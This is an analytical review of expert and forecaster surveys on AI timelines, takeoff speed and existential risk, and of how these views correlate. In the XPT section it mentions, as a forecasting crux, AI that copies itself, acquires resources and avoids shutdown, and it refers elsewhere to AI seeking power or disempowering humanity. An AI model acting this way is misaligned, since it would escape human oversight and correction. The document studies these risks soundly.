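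The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the new attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining disagreement, since each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used.

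Final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, with no overlap. The organisers had chosen people for holding opposite views and left out everyone in between, so a correlation calculated from these 22 people would probably overstate any correlation among forecasters in general. The project is useful because it shows which dates the two sides disagreed about.

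Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The project defined powerful AI as AI that beats humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. By the deadline formula, these probabilities explain none of the risk gap. But the camps may still have expected powerful AI at different times before 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues think timelines were an important driver of the disagreement. Sceptics argued, for example, that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs, and that new technology takes longer to develop than people expect. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

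The sceptics also had reasons for expecting a long delay after powerful AI exists. AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks may still need people for the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots, which are needed for power over the physical world, may lag well behind software. Societies may also choose not to use powerful AI. The median sceptic put the chance that it would exist by 2100 without wide deployment at about 20%, against 4% among the concerned. Asking only when AGI will arrive would miss this disagreement about what happens afterwards.

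Economic growth divided the camps in a similar way. The concerned gave a median probability of 43% to world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and the highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest among the concerned. But participants did not agree that such rapid progress would mean more risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that only well-controlled AI could make the economy grow that fast, and others that AI so useful would soon be dangerous.

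### What would change their minds

The camps and the organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and should change people's estimates of catastrophe risk. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent longer forecasting four.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more closely on some near-term questions than on others. On a question about AI coding, the sceptics' median was 70% and the concerned group's was 65%. For AI that creates and deploys new AI software on its own by 2030, the sceptics' median was 2% and the concerned group's was 10%. For a hundredfold drop, within a single month, in the computing power needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark, the medians were 2% and 15%.

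Settling these questions would hardly narrow the dispute about risk. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put this at 1% and the concerned at 25%. The median sceptic-concerned pair started 22.7 percentage points apart on risk, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that they should expect to be 21.5 points apart once they know the answer. Most of that convergence would come from the concerned lowering their risk estimates slightly if there were no such finding. If there were one, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but they thought that very unlikely.

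Participants' forecasts depended more on the views of people in their own circle. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to 32%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question in the set was whether superforecasters as a group would revise their views on AI risk. Learning from people whose judgement one trusts may well be sensible, but it means that the forecasts within each camp aren't independent. The XPT's experts and superforecasters may have clustered in the same way, in which case the gap between the two groups is closer to two independent observations than to 169.

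The two camps' estimates were closest over long periods. The project asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the world's population, or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned put the chance of at least one of these in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned placed most of that risk before 2100 (35%), while the sceptics placed 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that.

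The camps disagreed about more than timing, since the longer horizon explains only part of the narrowing between them. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 150 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, so most of the relative narrowing came from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, however, the wider set increased the gap by 2100 from 20 to 27, and the longer horizon then brought the camps within 10 points of each other.

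Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the first of these is about timelines. The difficulty of killing everyone can't fully explain the disagreement either, because the sceptics still gave a 1% chance, and the concerned 32%, to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The researchers saw a difference in outlook behind all four. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

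### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with the outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
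|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who gave later dates and lower risk estimates than the domain experts, underestimated it more. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' date of 2060, but a much weaker reason to distrust their risk estimate of 0.38%, because the difference in dates explains little of the gap in risk estimates.

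Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. Every coefficient was close to zero, so the more worried participants have so far been about as accurate as the less worried ones.

The 38 questions in that test covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A participant who was optimistic about technology in general would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. Accuracy on the AI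 questions alone could therefore still correlate with estimates of AI risk, in either direction, without this being visible in the overall score.

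## AI safety researchers and rationalist communities

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation across individuals was weak (−0.25). No such correlation is available for ESPAI or the XPT. Other polls of AI safety researchers and their online communities either asked only one of the two questions or did not report how the answers correlate.

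### The Summit survey

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. As in ESPAI, the definition concerned whether automation is feasible, not whether employers adopt it. Attendees gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. The risk question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

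| | Year AGI is 50% likely | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2033 | 25% |
| Mean | 2034 | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 14% to 50% |
| Full range | 2027 to 2045 | 5% to 95% |

A correlation of −0.25 means that about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared) is associated with differences in dates. If both sets of answers have roughly bell-shaped distributions, then in a randomly chosen pair of attendees, the one with the earlier date would have the higher risk estimate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. The half of the group with earlier dates would, on average, put the risk about ten percentage points higher than the other half. That is a meaningful difference, but it is small compared with the disagreement among people who give similar dates.

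Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.48 to +0.01 for a sample of 59 people, so the true correlation could be zero or nearly twice as strong as the published figure.

A single attendee could also have moved the result noticeably. The organisers didn't publish the standard deviation of the dates, but the quartiles and range suggest it was about four years. If the person who answered 2045 also gave the lowest risk estimate, 5%, those two answers would account for about a fifth of the correlation. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to such an extreme pair of answers.

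The 2100 deadline probably explains little of the correlation, because even the attendee with the latest date thought AGI was 50% likely by 2045. Suppose attendees' probabilities of AGI by 2100 had a standard deviation of four percentage points and fell steadily as their dates got later. If dates had no other connection with risk, the deadline would produce an r of only about −0.06. A standard deviation of eight points would produce −0.12, about half the published figure. That much variation is conceivable, since people with early dates can still assign some probability to a very long delay. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

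The wording of the questions would have weakened the correlation. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, so two people who expected the same future could give very different numbers. One didn't count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

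The dates have a similar complication. Several attendees said they gave later years because the definition included physical work. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer-based jobs. The middle half of the dates spans just five years, so differing views on robotics could account for much of the variation. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics may still think software alone is dangerous.

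### Dates and spending on misaligned AI

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). For takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, the average was −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer and accounted for almost all of the negative average.

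This fits the idea that people with early dates worry more about AI escaping human control. It may be a more specific sign of that worry than the risk estimates, which also include nuclear war and other causes. But attendees were judging where extra resources would help, not how dangerous each problem is. Someone can think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still believe that other problems are more neglected, and several attendees explained their answers by citing how neglected a problem was. The whole group gave an average of +0.78 to AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state.

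A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the organisers posted the results, pointed out another ambiguity. Some attendees may have assumed that the total budget could grow and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. If people with early dates were more likely to want the whole field to grow, they would ask for more work on misaligned AI even if they were no more worried about it than about other risks. Comparing the two groups' answers on all the problems would help separate these explanations.

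### Who was in the room

The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, given them memos by prominent people with that outlook, and then presented the poll as the view of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that people with this outlook account for about 30% of thinking on the subject.

One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them. The memos the commenter complained about argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, so they give more reason to doubt the +0.78 than to doubt the correlation between dates and risk.

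A second commenter named five schools of thought that the invitations might have missed, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is unusually pessimistic about AI. An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented. The second commenter cared more about whether the strongest critics in each school had been invited, and guessed that the Summit would do neither very well nor very badly by that standard.

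Attendance also depends on when people expect AGI. As a third commenter noted, people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make AI safety their career, and those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. The median of 2033 therefore can't be taken to represent AI researchers in general, or even everyone concerned about AI. The correlation can't be generalized to these groups either, because a narrower range of dates usually weakens r, and selecting people by both their dates and their worries can distort it in either direction.

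### Two surveys of risk without dates

Five years earlier, in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a similar group, but only about risk. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports that he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. Those surveyed worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

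For both questions, respondents estimated how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less" than it could have been. The cause in the first question was that humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and in the second that AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

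No respondent gave a date, so the survey can't show whether dates correlate with risk estimates. One respondent put both risks at about 2% but the probability of humans ever achieving AGI at about 94%, so doubt that AGI will ever arrive doesn't explain the low estimate. At the other extreme, another respondent answered 98% and 96%. The questions had no deadline, so this disagreement can't come from different views about how much of the danger falls before a particular year.

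Estimates varied widely by employer. On the second question, the mean was 80% among the five respondents from MIRI, about 21% among those from OpenAI, and 28% among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. A future survey that also asks for dates will need to report results with and without MIRI staff, because even a few people with such high estimates could produce a correlation if their dates were also unusual.

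In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a claim close to the first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of the five did so (58%). Bensinger thought views had probably shifted since 2017, but also took the result as evidence against the original prediction. Since even someone who knows a community well can misjudge what its members believe, it is better not to rely on impressions of whether its most worried members also have the shortest timelines.

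At about the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations. They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe was 10%, and the mean was 23%. These estimates are lower than those in Bensinger's survey, even though they also covered catastrophes caused by people misusing AI.

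Bensinger suggested that the answer format might have contributed to the difference. Carlier and colleagues listed fourteen probabilities below 10% and two above 90%, which could make low answers seem more normal. MIRI staff were also rarer in their sample, at one of the 43 people who named an employer, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. The answer format makes it hard to compare the levels of risk in the two surveys, but it would affect a correlation less, because lowering everyone's estimates need not change who is more worried than whom.

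As far as the published questions show, Carlier and colleagues didn't ask for an AGI date either, but they asked the same people for the risk within the next 50 years. The mean was 12%. Unlike medians, means from the same people can be subtracted, so on average these respondents placed 11 of their 23 percentage points of risk more than 50 years away. Some must have expected AGI to arrive late or catastrophe to come long after it.

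A crude way to look for a link between timing and danger in their data would be to check whether the share of the risk that each person places within 50 years correlates with their total risk estimate. But the total is also the denominator of that share, so errors in it would bias the correlation towards linking earlier risk with lower total risk, even if the two beliefs were unrelated. A direct question about dates would avoid this problem.

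### Separate polls on the Effective Altruism Forum

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum has since polled other users on both subjects, but in separate posts. In *Quick polls on AI timelines*, users picked one of 21 years on a scale. Their median estimate of the year by which AI would do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now was 2035. The user who ran the poll suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, and that the forum's users as a whole would give later dates.

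Some people who expect AGI late may also have found the question impossible to answer. One put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000, but had no idea how to choose a median year after that. To illustrate, this person used a random number generator to get 2158 and then 2083, and asked why either was a worse guess than anyone else's. If people like this leave the question blank, a survey loses the answers needed to test whether people who expect AGI very late also give low risk estimates.

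The author also asked when the world would "get crazy", for instance through mass unemployment, widespread unrest or very rapid economic growth. The median was again 2035. The medians, with some allowance for the gaps between positions on the scale, put this about one year after AGI. But when the author matched each person's two answers, as a correlation requires, the typical gap was about three years.

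The author didn't match dates with risk estimates. The risk estimates came from *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which had far fewer voters, some of them from the site LessWrong. Twelve people estimated the probability that AGI would cause a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and the median was 15%. The last three questions, including the one about the overall probability of doom, had only five to seven answers each.

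Votes in these polls are linked to usernames, so anyone could look for people who voted in both, but the sample would be too small to reveal much. Even if all twelve had also given a date, the correlation (r) would have to reach about 0.57 in either direction for its 95% interval to exclude zero. With seven people, it would have to reach 0.75.

The doom poll is more useful as evidence of how people define doom. Respondents picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom from a list of eleven, which ranged from mass suffering to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality is greater. About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count AI taking control without mass deaths as doom.

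The author did count disempowerment as doom, at least if AI also prevented humans from settling space, and gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life from AGI and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The same beliefs could therefore lead to a P(doom) of 15% or about 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts. If respondents choose their own definition, differences like this will probably weaken any correlation between P(doom) and timelines. The Summit's organisers avoided the worst of this problem by naming permanent disempowerment in the question, although attendees disagreed about what it meant.

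### Two larger sources of paired answers

LessWrong is the main discussion site of the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their own reasoning and often write about AI. A volunteer runs an annual census of its users. The 2023 and 2024 censuses included questions about the year of the "singularity" and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The same people could answer both questions, but the answers to each were published separately.

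A second source covers people closer to AI safety. AI Digest, which runs an annual forecasting survey, recruited 421 people for its 2025 edition, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Respondents forecast when HLMI, defined as in ESPAI, would arrive and gave a probability that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results but not the correlation between the two estimates.

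| | LessWrong, 2023 | LessWrong, 2024 | AI Digest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 558 | 279 | 421 |
| Event dated | Singularity | Singularity | HLMI |
| Dates | Median 2040, middle half 2033 to 2060 | Median 2040, middle half 2032 to 2060 | Half by 2030, 90% by 2040 |
| Risk | Median 35%, from any cause | Median 30%, from any cause | Three quarters gave over 10%, assuming HLMI |
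| Smallest r whose 95% interval excludes zero | About 0.10 | About 0.14 | About 0.10 |

The last row assumes that nearly everyone who gave a date also gave a risk estimate. If so, any of the three could give a much more precise correlation than the Summit survey. In the 2023 census, for example, 397 people gave a singularity year, so a correlation of −0.25 would have a 95% interval from about −0.34 to −0.16, which excludes zero.

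The 2023 census data are easy to misread because the question headed "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)" asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. The median answer was 65%, which the table converts to a 35% risk. If respondents who gave earlier years also saw higher risk, the raw file would therefore show a positive correlation between the year and the answer.

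One reader warned that respondents who skimmed the question could easily answer the opposite one. If a random 10% of respondents did this, the correlation would shrink by about a fifth. The census-taker corrected the question for 2024, so that year's answers are safer to use despite the smaller sample.

Both years' data also include extreme dates, so an analyst should again use ranks. In 2024, the mean singularity year fell from 2677 to 2062 when the census-taker removed answers in the past or after the year 3000, but the median stayed at 2040.

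The meaning of the dates is less clear. *Quick polls on AI timelines* notes that people use "singularity" to mean either a point beyond which nobody can predict events or explosive economic growth. The 2023 census's second date question asked when AI would do the intellectual tasks of human experts, and the median answer was 2030. Although this wording seems more precise, about 30 of the 425 people who answered gave 2023 or an earlier year, and some of them argued that GPT models could already do such tasks. Someone who thinks this has already happened may not expect anything dramatic soon, so it would be a mistake to treat these answers as the shortest timelines in the sample.

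The census has one advantage over the Summit survey, in that it includes people who don't work on AI risk. In 2024 only 24% of those who answered considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta". An analyst could calculate r separately for members and non-members. If it were clearly negative in both groups, the correlation couldn't simply come from alignment researchers giving earlier dates and worrying more than everyone else. But there were only about 60 members, so r for that group would be as imprecise as the Summit survey's estimate.

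The AI Digest data suit the question better because the risk estimates concern AI specifically and assume that HLMI exists. Their main drawback is the narrow range of dates.

Epoch AI did compare the HLMI dates with forecasts of AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Across the whole survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. Timelines need not match benchmark forecasts in this way. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, have very different timelines, mainly because they disagree about how strongly progress on benchmarks indicates progress towards HLMI.

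In the XPT, by contrast, short-run forecasts hardly differed between the people most and least worried about AI. If both patterns held in the same group, then expecting fast AI progress over the next year couldn't be the main reason early dates go with high risk estimates. The two groups are too different to assume this, but it could be tested directly with the AI Digest data, since the same people forecast benchmarks, HLMI and extremely bad outcomes.

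The benchmark results also give little reason to trust one group's dates over the other's. The forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the five benchmarks, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

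## Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Few surveys have asked about takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. ESPAI has asked about both since 2016, but nobody seems to have published a correlation coefficient between either set of answers and HLMI dates or extinction risk. The closest is an informal check of a few pairs of questions, which found no visible correlation. Most writing on the subject concerns how strongly these views *ought* to be correlated.

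### ESPAI's three takeoff questions

The first question asks how likely it is that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct, meaning that AI doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The other two ask what will have happened two years and thirty years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

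| Question | 2016 | 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | About even chance | About even chance |
| Technological progress dramatically faster, 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions, 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% |

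They conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought one quite possible.

Someone can accept the argument in the first question and still expect a slow takeoff, because the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all research. HLMI only means that AI *could* do it, and laboratories might take years to hand the work over. Answers to the other two questions can distinguish very fast takeoffs from the rest, but not moderate takeoffs from slow ones. Someone who expects vastly superhuman AI three years after HLMI and someone who expects it after twenty-five could both give it a 5% chance within two years and a 90% chance within thirty.

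These two questions, like the one about HLMI's long-run effects, are conditional on HLMI arriving. A correlation between the answers and forecast HLMI dates therefore can't come from a deadline in the question or from doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a finer measure of takeoff speed. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked users how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow an early form of AGI. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 332 forecasters was about 33 months. A year earlier, the median from 283 forecasters was 42 months, with half of the probability between 12 and 142 months. According to Grace and colleagues, Metaculus users also moved their median date for AGI from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so the expected time to AGI and the expected length of takeoff both shortened over roughly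 the same period. This doesn't show that the users with the earliest dates expect the fastest takeoffs.

The choice of measure could also change who counts as expecting a fast takeoff. Christiano's test depends on how quickly world output doubles, but *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a future in which AI improves gradually and barely affects the wider economy until it is almost transformative, when output suddenly jumps. Someone who expects this would answer "slow" to a survey about AI progress and "fast" to one about output. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists fast and slow takeoff among the widely used concepts that Larsen, an AI safety researcher, considers too unclear for how heavily people rely on them.

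### Russell's problem

ESPAI's main question about alignment difficulty concerns Russell's warning that advanced AI may follow people's instructions literally and miss what they meant. In 2023, 57% of respondents called this problem harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who called it much harder, and 54% thought it was very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

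How valuable respondents think it is to work on the problem today may depend partly on when they expect HLMI. A researcher who expects it in 2090 can think the problem is extremely hard and still believe that it can wait, or that nobody can make much progress until the relevant systems exist. If so, HLMI dates should correlate more strongly with ratings of the value of working on the problem today than with ratings of its difficulty, though nobody seems to have checked this.

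Respondents rated the alignment problem as harder and more important in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, yet their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. People who think alignment is harder therefore do not necessarily give higher risk estimates. They may expect researchers to solve the problem in time, or badly aligned AI to do limited damage.

The 2023 survey also included less direct measures. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. In another question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Answers to either question might predict extinction estimates better than answers about Russell's problem, because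 neither question asks for a comparison with the rest of AI research.

### A general factor of doom

Heninger got the idea for his 2022 post from a survey about climate change. The climate experts who expected the worst damage and had the least confidence in efforts to cut emissions were also the most opposed to geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet. He thought this was backwards, because people who think the current plan is failing should be more open to another one. He guessed that many of the experts answered every question based on a single overall sense of doom.

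Heninger suspected that something similar happens with AI, and listed nine questions on which a person could be gloomy or hopeful. They include how soon AGI will arrive, how abrupt the takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values or keep it open to correction, whether small alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to design and enforce rules for AI research. Some of these answers should correlate. For example, someone who believes AGI is simple to build might expect it to arrive early and take off fast, and someone who believes aligning anything is hard might expect difficulty aligning both machines and governments. But neither belief implies the other, so he argued that a correlation across all nine answers would point to a general factor of doom. He recommended answering each question separately, combining the answers into several plausible futures,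 and only then estimating P(doom).

The climate example is weaker evidence than it appears, because two other explanations would produce the same pattern without any general pessimism. One commenter suggested that the experts preferred cutting emissions and saw geoengineering as a rival solution. Another pointed out that opposing a policy is different from expecting it to fail.

Heninger admitted that he had only a vague impression that AI safety researchers' views were correlated in this way. He did look at three pairs of questions in the 2022 ESPAI data:

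- the chance of much faster technological progress within two years of HLMI, and the year by which HLMI is 50% likely
- the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI, and the chance of HLMI within 20 years
- the chance of extinction because humans lose control of AI, and the chance of HLMI within 10 years

He saw no correlation in any of the pairs, but he gave no coefficients, and a modest correlation is hard to see in a scatter plot. Only 162 people answered the 2022 question about losing control of AI, and about half of the survey's respondents gave years for HLMI instead of probabilities, so the third pair covered at most about 80 people. With that many people, r would have to reach about 0.22 for its 95% interval to exclude zero, by Fisher's formula. His check is good evidence against a strong correlation among machine learning researchers, but it could easily have missed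 one as weak as the −0.25 at the Summit on Existential Security.

Heninger didn't know how to interpret the result. He thought the researchers might have been using several detailed models of the future, or might not have had even a simple one. He also thought the survey had little bearing on his suspicion, which was about AI safety researchers.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo answered that timelines, takeoff speeds and P(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and that he was a bit surprised people's views weren't more so. Richard Korzekwa, one of the researchers who run ESPAI, partly agreed. If someone believes that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning, then early arrival, a fast takeoff, difficult alignment and poor coordination all follow from that belief, and bias isn't needed to explain why these views go together.

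But Korzekwa named four other gloomy views that this belief doesn't explain:

- Even a serious accident won't change anyone's behaviour.
- Someone will pour resources into AGI however hard others try to prevent it.
- Less general AI has no strategic importance.
- Computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate.

He thought that people who hold the first set of views often seem to hold these as well. Kokotajlo replied that in theory the four should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and that measuring the actual correlation would show how much of a general doom bias people have.

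This is a better test than correlating dates with P(doom), because bias and sound reasoning would produce different results. If people with early dates were also unusually sure that accidents would change nothing, that would be hard to explain without something like Heninger's general factor. But a shared reading list could produce the same pattern, so the test would work best on people who don't all belong to one community. Nobody appears to have run this test in a survey.

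### The poll and the Metaculus question

Kokotajlo linked to a poll and a Metaculus question as evidence about how views correlate. The poll was almost certainly the one that Eli Lifland (as elifland) posted in *Forecasting thread* in September 2022, because Kokotajlo commented beneath it in October that it was "now a Metaculus question". For each of five periods, about 40 people estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in that period. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) uses nearly the same periods, and the table gives its estimates as of November 2025, three years after Kokotajlo cited it.

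| If AGI arrives | Poll, approximate median | Lifland's own answer | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 86% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 72% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 65% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 45% | 50% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 45% | 15% |

Estimated risk is lower for later AGI arrival in all three columns, but these forecasts are conditional on when AGI arrives, so they don't show whether people who *expect* early AGI report higher overall risk. The poll had no question about when voters expected AGI, and neither source had one about takeoff speed. Kokotajlo may well have been right that people's views are only weakly correlated, but these numbers can't confirm it.

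His own answers to the two questions differed. He put the risk at 95% if AGI came before 2025 and at 50% if it came after 2040, and said the second figure was higher than he had expected. If he had shared the later timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, his overall P(doom) would have been below 50%. But he expected AGI much sooner, so if it arrived in 2042, either Cotra had been roughly right or something strange had happened, such as a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a ban that held for 15 years until North Korea broke it. By then computing power would be cheap and plentiful, so takeoff would be faster and more dangerous than in a world where AGI had simply been hard to build.

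Lifland's explanation involves alignment difficulty. He divided his 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three parts: 10 percentage points for worlds where alignment is fairly easy, 20 for worlds where researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, and 20 for worlds where they also get a lot of help from governments and companies that slow down. He thought extra time hardly matters in the first case and matters most in the second, where it lets the field grow. He was unsure whether it helps in the third, because the companies leading a later race might care less about safety.

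On this view, how much expecting AI early raises someone's risk estimate depends on how hard they think alignment is. A survey that includes both people who think alignment is easy and people who think it is hard could therefore find a weak overall correlation between timelines and risk, even if the correlation is strong among those who think it is hard. Splitting ESPAI's respondents by their answer to the difficulty question would be a simple way to check for this.

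### Why early AGI could mean a fast or a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo's reply implies that if AI systems can do useful research well before AGI, takeoff will be gradual, because large changes start before AGI, but AGI will also come earlier, because these systems speed up the remaining work. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* models this. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and finds that counting the work of pre-AGI systems shortens timelines. Assuming AGI by 2100, it tentatively estimates a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three.

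The other effect comes from how much computing power it takes to train AGI. The more it takes, the later and more gradually AGI arrives.

Which effect wins in a survey depends on what the respondents disagree about. Imagine four forecasters who accept both effects. They agree that a lot of early help from AI brings AGI forward by five years and makes the takeoff four years longer, and that each five-year delay from higher training requirements adds one year to the takeoff. They disagree about how much help there will be and how high the requirements are:

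| | Little early help from AI | A lot of early help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low training requirements | AGI in 2035, 1-year takeoff | AGI in 2030, 5-year takeoff |
| High training requirements | AGI in 2055, 5-year takeoff | AGI in 2050, 9-year takeoff |

Across these four, the correlation between arrival year and length of takeoff is +0.51, so earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff. If their disagreement about training requirements accounted for a difference of only two years in arrival dates instead of twenty, the correlation would be −0.89 and earlier arrival would go with slower takeoff, even though everyone's beliefs about cause and effect would be the same.

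Heninger cited Christiano as seeming to think that short timelines and fast takeoffs are anti-correlated. Kokotajlo agreed that a slow takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner *for a given level of difficulty*, but he thought differences in difficulty matter more, so that short timelines and fast takeoffs are positively correlated overall. He recalled Christiano saying much the same about AGI before 2030. In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano had said that if AGI were only ten years away, he would expect the takeoff to last about a year.

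Kokotajlo and Christiano both believed that early AGI and a slow takeoff don't fit together, but they drew different conclusions. Kokotajlo found the arguments for early AGI more solid than those for a slow takeoff, so he put about 70% on a fast takeoff. Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff and doubted that AGI would come within ten years. If many people reason in one of these two ways, a survey would find that early dates go with fast takeoffs because of this shared belief.

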